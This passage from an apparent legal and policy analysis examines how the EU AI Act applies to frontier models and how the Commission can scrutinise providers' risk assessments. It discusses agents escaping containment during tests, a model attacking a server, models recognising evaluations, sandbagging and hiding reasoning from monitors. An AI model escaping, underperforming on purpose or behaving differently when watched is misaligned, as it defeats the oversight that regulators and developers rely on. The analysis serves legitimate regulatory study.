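The competing readings lead to different results depending on what the company did with the model. The table covers the case where the model has systemic risk and the company already sells another model in the EU.

| What happened to the model | If duties begin at release | If duties begin with pre-training | What the Commission may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in the EU weeks after the incident | No duty during the test, but the incident matters to the risk assessment at release | Duties applied during the test | Details of the incident and the company's response |
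| Never released | No duty for this model | Duties probably applied while the company planned an EU release | Facts about its status, and anything relevant to the model on sale |
| Used only inside the company | Duties apply if the internal use counts as placing on the market | Duties may apply before that use begins | Who uses the model, where and for what |
| Released only outside the EU | No duty, unless it reaches the EU through another product | Probably the same | How the company keeps it off the EU market, and any connection to the model on sale |

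The Commission's case is easiest when the provider releases the model after the incident. If an agent escapes on 10 August and the provider releases the model on 31 August, the provider should have considered the escape before the release. It must therefore explain what it learned from the incident, even if it had no duties during the test. Whether it had duties during the test only affects whether the Commission can also treat the weak containment as a breach.

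The Commission's position is weakest when the company never releases the model. It may struggle to prove that the company intended to sell the model in the EU, and withdrawal from the market would achieve nothing. Pandit notes that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators clarify what measures they could require, such as restrictions on internet access until the company fixes the safety problems. The Commission could apply such restrictions to an unreleased model only if the Act covers that model.

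Internal use is the most disputed case. Under recital 97, the obligations do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission infers that a model counts as placed on the market if either condition fails, which is a natural reading but not one the recital expressly supports. A model used internally to answer customers' questions would probably count as placed on the market, while one that only summarises staff meetings probably would not.

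The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. It cannot treat all testing as placing on the market. Companies test models to sell them, so if every test were an internal process essential to a product, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing.

Pistillo makes a narrower argument. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when the provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. An internal coding assistant could qualify. But Article 3(11) requires the use to be "in the Union", so the argument would be stronger for an assistant used by engineers in Dublin than for one used by engineers in San Francisco.

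A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the exemption could cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not a model that helps a company build its next product. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe.

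If the company releases the model only outside the EU, another firm may still build it into a European product. Under the guidelines, the original developer is then the provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the firm that sells the product becomes the provider. An attack by the model on a server in France would not change this, because the attack does not supply the model to anyone there, though it may still break French law.

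### What a court would have to decide

The Court of Justice would have to decide whether "development" in Article 55 creates a duty during testing or only requires the provider, once it releases the model, to consider risks from that period. It would also have to decide whether a new version of a released model is still "prior to" its placing on the market, and what internal use counts as placing on the market. If a model escaped during a laboratory test, the Court might also have to decide whether an accident can turn that test into real-world testing.

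A challenge to an information request might not produce these answers. The General Court could uphold the request simply because the Commission reasonably needed the facts to decide whether the Act applied. If a provider challenged a fine for inadequate risk assessment, the court would find it much harder to avoid ruling on the scope of the duty. The provider could then cite the sentence on the Commission's website to argue that it had not been negligent, although the guidelines had set out the broader reading a year before the incidents.

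Parliament and the Council could settle the question sooner by amending the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape from testing. He also thinks the Commission's promise to assess each incident individually does not provide enough legal certainty. His criticism is fair, because a company has to choose its safeguards before a test begins, when it cannot know how the Commission will classify an incident.

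## What the answers can show about a provider's risk assessment

Even if a provider accepts that the Act applies to its model and answers every question on time, the Commission still has to work out how the company judged the model's risks. Test results alone don't show this, because two companies could get the same score on a biology test and only one of them release its model. The difference would come from their decisions about which risks to study, how to test for them and how much risk to accept. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a candid, detailed system card can still give readers only part of what they need to trace the company's conclusion back to the record of its decision. The Commission can ask the provider for the missing information.

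### Five decisions and how to question them

Signatories of the Code record these decisions in the documents they must give the AI Office or keep for it. A provider that has not signed may have none of these documents, but it must have made similar decisions if it assessed its risks at all. The Commission can therefore ask it the same questions.

| Decision | Where a signatory records it | A question that exposes the judgement | A weak answer |
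|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to study | Framework and Model Report | Which risks did you consider and set aside, and why? | "We assessed all relevant risks" |
| How to test the model | Model Report and technical records | What could the testers have done with more time or better tools? | A table of scores without the methods |
| How much risk to accept | Framework, applied in the Model Report | What result would have changed your conclusion? | "The risk remains within acceptable limits" |
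| Which safeguards to use | Model Report and technical records | How often did each safeguard fail, and when was it switched off? | A description of how the safeguard should work |
| Whether to release | Model Report and records of key decisions | Who could have stopped the release, and what had they read? | "Leadership approved the release after a thorough review" |

A provider that leaves a risk out of its assessment has no bad results to report on it. The omission may be justified, since a model that produces only text cannot imitate the sound of a politician's voice. But the Model Report will mostly cover the risks the provider included, so the Commission should ask about the ones it rejected.

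Test results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, because it refuses, or because the testers gave it poor tools. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) explains that the company ran several biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals lowered the ordinary version's scores. The helpful-only version also occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The Commission could check this by asking how many tasks the model refused and how the company scored them.

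Small changes to a test can also reverse which of two models scores higher. On the older version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right, since both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But if a company relies on a small difference between two models, the Commission should ask whether the difference would remain under other settings.

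Sample sizes are often small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result gave one right or wrong answer and the model got about half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 21 percentage points. A small sample is acceptable in a test that OpenAI calls exploratory, but it would be a fault if the company used the score to justify a release.

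An average can also hide disagreement. Two chemistry experts who tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1 rated its help 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third rated it 0. The average is 2, which none of them gave. The Commission would learn more from the third expert's notes than from the average, because the notes might show whether the model was weak or the expert asked the wrong questions.

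A company must then decide how much uncertainty it can tolerate. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. One of its two reasons was that it saw no sustained doubling of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, but Mowshowitz disagrees. If METR's estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, 1.9 is below the limit of 2, but the range leaves a real chance that the true figure is above it. The Commission could ask how likely Anthropic thought this was, and what probability would have changed its decision.

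An "inconclusive" test result calls for a follow-up question. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between models and used simulated people as targets. These are good reasons to distrust the test, but they are not evidence that the model is safe. A strong answer to the follow-up question would describe a better test the company has since run, or the safeguards it is using in the meantime.

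Companies may also drop a test altogether. Anthropic plans to stop reporting a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, because it is increasingly concerned that a good score does not mean the designs would work biologically. It published the September results anyway, which makes this a fairly reassuring example. The Commission could still ask when Anthropic first doubted the test and whether it had relied on earlier scores.

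The table's question about safeguards has come up in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters had been off for eleven months for contractors who provide feedback on its models, and that it downgraded its own verdict from February. A general description of the filters could have been accurate throughout that period and still misled a reader about how much of the traffic they covered.

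### Outside evaluators and the people who sign off

"Independent evaluation" can describe very different arrangements. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 concern an early version of the model and date from 23 September, 47 days before the release (METR, 2026). In both cases METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

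None of this means Anthropic changed METR's conclusions. But both assessments covered the model's ability to do AI research, so neither can support a claim about biological weapons. The Commission could ask a provider what access its evaluators requested and did not get, how the version they tested differed from the released one, and what their report contained before the company edited it.

The Commission also needs to know who accepted the remaining risk. According to the European Commission's study of how signatories allocate responsibility for risk, the people responsible must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. An organisation chart would therefore be a weak answer, because it would not show whether they had these resources. For example, a head of assurance who received a 300-page assessment the evening before the release would have had no realistic chance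 to object.

A better answer would include the version of the assessment each person read, when they received it, and any objections they made. Anthropic also publishes Claude's review of its alignment assessment. This may catch errors, but a review by the model under assessment is hardly independent. It would be more useful to ask what Anthropic changed because of the review.

### An example: Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

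On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

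In the September card, Anthropic defines the lower threshold, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. A model crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The card names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area, so a request about this judgement would go to that company.

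For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams to work with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one involving rare-earth elements and the other viruses that infect bacteria. The system card results that Mowshowitz quotes are mixed. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacterial virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed poor judgement about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

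Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable on this evidence. Saving a team two weeks is different from replacing a leading specialist, and a plan that experts consider barely feasible suggests that the team still needed one. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks how much higher the number would have had to be to meet the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have changed its decision, or whether the company would have kept the decision and cited another weakness in the model.

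The published documents leave other gaps. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which may fill some of them. The table shows what the Commission could request if the report does not.

| Issue | What Anthropic has published | What a request could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | A definition in words | Any internal cut-off scores, and when the company set them |
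| A change to the threshold | A section on the change in the August Risk Report | Earlier drafts, and whether Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the old threshold |
| Elicitation | A statement that teams had significant operational problems | Logs of the problems, and any repeat of the exercise after fixing them |
| Grading | Summary scores and estimates | Each grader's marks, comments and instructions |
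| The tested version | General descriptions of the versions used | A list matching every test to a version, with any results that changed between them |
| Disagreement | The company's conclusion | Written objections and the record of the final decision |

The operational problems may be the most important gap. According to the card, they may have come from the products and tools around the model rather than from its abilities. If so, the same model might have helped the teams more with better software, and the low feasibility scores would partly measure the software. The Commission should ask whether Anthropic estimated the size of this effect.

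Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A company may sensibly revise a threshold as it learns more about the risk. But if it makes the threshold harder to cross shortly before testing a stronger model, the Commission will want to see the reasons the company recorded at the time.

An earlier exercise makes the judgement less certain. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and its partner Frontier Design Group had five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams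 on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. This does not establish that the model met the CB-2 definition, because the specialists were not necessarily world leaders and the task was defensive, and five teams are too few to show how close it came.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

Participants and graders in the Mythos 5.2 exercise had to guess how teams would have done without the model, but a randomised trial can measure this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or internet access alone. Participants then attempted tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled a procedure for producing a virus. The two groups had similar experience at the start,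 averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a questionnaire.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit from those models than against a modest one.

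Computer-based tests from the same month gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI had no advantage on one virology test with long written answers, scoring 0.534 compared with 0.582 for those without it.

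The two studies used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other. People may learn a correct answer from a model and still contaminate their cells. A provider that reports only computer-based tests should therefore explain how it got from those scores to a conclusion about what people could do in a laboratory. Nor could a provider use Hong and colleagues' result to show that its current model is harmless, because they tested models from mid-2025 and their participants were novices, who are relevant to CB-1 rather than CB-2. Nobody could run the equivalent trial for CB-2 with 153 world-leading specialists, so the Commission cannot reasonably expect one, but it can expect a provider to acknowledge that its evidence on CB-2 is weaker.

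### Martino Lena's proposal to make choices visible

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to more documents will not by itself show outsiders which of a company's decisions involved values. Companies report findings and methods, but deciding what "safe" means or when to stop testing also involves values. When a company presents such a decision as a technical step, outsiders may not notice that it could have decided differently.

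One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted this as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 53% if they are left out. OpenAI's method is cautious because it errs toward overestimating a dangerous ability, and the company disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the card does not present the method as a choice about which kind of error to prefer.

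Two other examples concern decisions that better tests could not settle. OpenAI released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but committed a few days later to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that regulators are relying on companies' good faith.

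Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where companies must make such choices. It could follow the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, a provider would record its decision and the principles behind it. The AI Office could then compare providers and ask an outlier to explain its choice, without requiring them all to choose the same answer. For instance, it could easily see if four providers counted refusals as successes and one counted them as failures.

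The proposed standard list would help the Commission ask precise questions and compare the answers. Martino Lena wants to introduce the list in the next revision of the Code, but the Commission could use it before then in requests under Article 91, as long as each question helped it assess compliance with a duty.

That possibility also weakens part of Martino Lena's argument, that companies are not compelled to disclose these choices as decisions. The gap in disclosure comes more from what the Commission asks than from a lack of power to ask. The Code already requires signatories to justify the risks they accept and keep records of key decisions, and Article 91 lets the Commission ask any provider for its reasons, subject to the protection against self-incrimination.

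Companies could also fill in a taxonomy with polished but uninformative statements. A provider might write that it "balanced safety and accessibility" for every decision, and the answers on a regulator-owned form would then be comparable without being useful. Officials would make this harder by asking for a document from the time of the decision and an alternative that the company rejected.

Values are also difficult to separate from technical judgement. Whether to count refusals as successes depends partly on what a company wants to avoid and partly on evidence about whether the model could do the tasks it refused. Labelling the decision as value-laden might discourage the AI Office from asking for that evidence. A long taxonomy could also become a checklist, with companies carefully documenting the listed choices while a new one goes unnoticed. The best taxonomy would probably be a short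 list that the AI Office revises after incidents and that companies can add to.

### Truthful answers about tests the model suspected

A complete and honest answer can still give a misleading picture of a model. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves. If a model behaves better when it considers this possibility, the provider can report every result correctly and still underestimate the risk.

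The 96% figure makes reassuring results less informative, although it does not show that the model changed its behaviour or was certain it was being tested. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 tests and the model suspects an evaluation in 960 of them, leaving 40 in which it showed no suspicion. If it misbehaved in 5% of such situations, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40 tests (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). A provider that reported only the overall result from 1,000 tests would leave out how few of them were informative.

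Anthropic's August risk assessment lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model could also hide abilities by performing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In September, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. But it also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. A monitor that relies on that reasoning would then be less likely to catch sandbagging.

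The Commission should therefore ask for results split by whether the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and for any experiments in which the company tried to make the model more or less likely to suspect one. It could also ask how the model's behaviour in tests compared with its behaviour in ordinary use. A company that answers only that its model "showed no signs of deception" has not addressed the problem, because an honest model and a deceptive one that hid it well would both show no signs.

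### Checking the provider's account

Penalties for false answers give a company a reason to be accurate, but they cannot help if the company is honestly mistaken or the Commission never discovers a lie, so the Commission needs evidence from other sources.

Some checks require only arithmetic. Suppose a provider reports that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, trained its model for 60 days. At 40% of their full speed, they would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the provider declared a total of 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, it would need to explain the difference. The Commission could compare both figures with the reported energy use. These checks would catch mistakes and careless lies, but a provider could still supply false figures that agreed with one another.

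Other sources can test the judgement behind the figures.

| Source | What it can add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Evidence of how the model and its safeguards performed in practice | The provider must notice the incident and report it |
| Whistleblowers | Internal objections, undisclosed incidents and missing records | Nobody can plan for one, and an employee may know only part of the story |
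| Outside evaluators | Tests that the provider did not design or score | The provider usually controls their access |
| The AI Office's own evaluations | Tests with access that the provider must grant | They take time and staff, and may come long after the release |

Incident reports are especially useful when they contradict an earlier prediction. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as very low, but raised the rating to low after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests because it had become less certain. The Commission can compare the assessments from before and after such an incident and ask which assumption failed.

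A whistleblower can provide evidence that is hardest to get any other way, such as a message showing that managers knew a test was faulty. The Commission would still need to check the claim, since an employee who lost an internal argument may sincerely exaggerate its importance. The information is probably most useful for deciding what to request next. If an official knows a memo's date and title, they can ask for it by name, which makes it much harder for the provider to overlook.

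The AI Office's own evaluation is the strongest check on what a model can do now, but it is a weaker check on what the company knew when it released the model, so the Commission also needs documents from that time. The model may also recognize the Office's tests as tests, which is the problem the UK institute found. Unlike most outside evaluators, the Office can demand the access it needs instead of negotiating for it.

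### Verification and evaluators inside the company

The civil society organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to verify providers' claims. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, this is because the most demanding obligations in the Act depend on providers' own declarations. The argument is sound, but the Commission already has much of the legal power it needs. It doesn't have enough people with the skills to use that power. Checking one company's computation might take an afternoon, but repeating its biology evaluation could take months and require scarce experts.

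Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. A team present before a release could see the discussions as they happened and notice when a company dropped a test, rather than reconstructing them from documents a year later. The Commission probably could not impose a permanent team under the current rules. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model for particular purposes, which is hard to read as allowing a permanent team, and a company could reasonably object that most of what the team saw would have nothing to do with compliance. A permanent team would still be possible if the company agreed to host it or if Parliament and the Council amended the Act.

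The AI Office is exploring a related approach called "embedded evaluations", in which qualified evaluators from outside the company get access similar to an employee's for an extended period, including to internal models, systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would be independent experts, whereas Hungary's proposal involves EU teams. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027.

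Embedded evaluators could learn things that are hard to establish through an information request. They could check whether a safeguard was actually running, ask the engineer who wrote a test what worried them about it, and examine a model before the company had settled on an account of its risks. METR's work gives some indication of the difference. When it published its September observations on Mythos 5.2, it warned readers to consult its later assessment of research at Anthropic for a broader understanding, because the later assessment drew on much more internal information.

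Evaluators who spend months working closely with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, or soften findings in the hope of being invited back. The European Commission therefore asks about cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. It also asks who should judge evaluators' qualifications, which systemic risks suit this kind of evaluation, and how to settle disputes if evaluators want to look beyond the agreed scope.

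Publication may be the hardest of these questions. The European Commission suggests that evaluators might be able to publish the terms of their work and any access the company refused, and that reports might indicate whether redactions affect the conclusions. These rights would be valuable because readers could then tell an evaluator who found no problem from one who was not allowed to look. If the company receives a report from an embedded evaluator and does not publish it, the Commission can still request it under Article 91.
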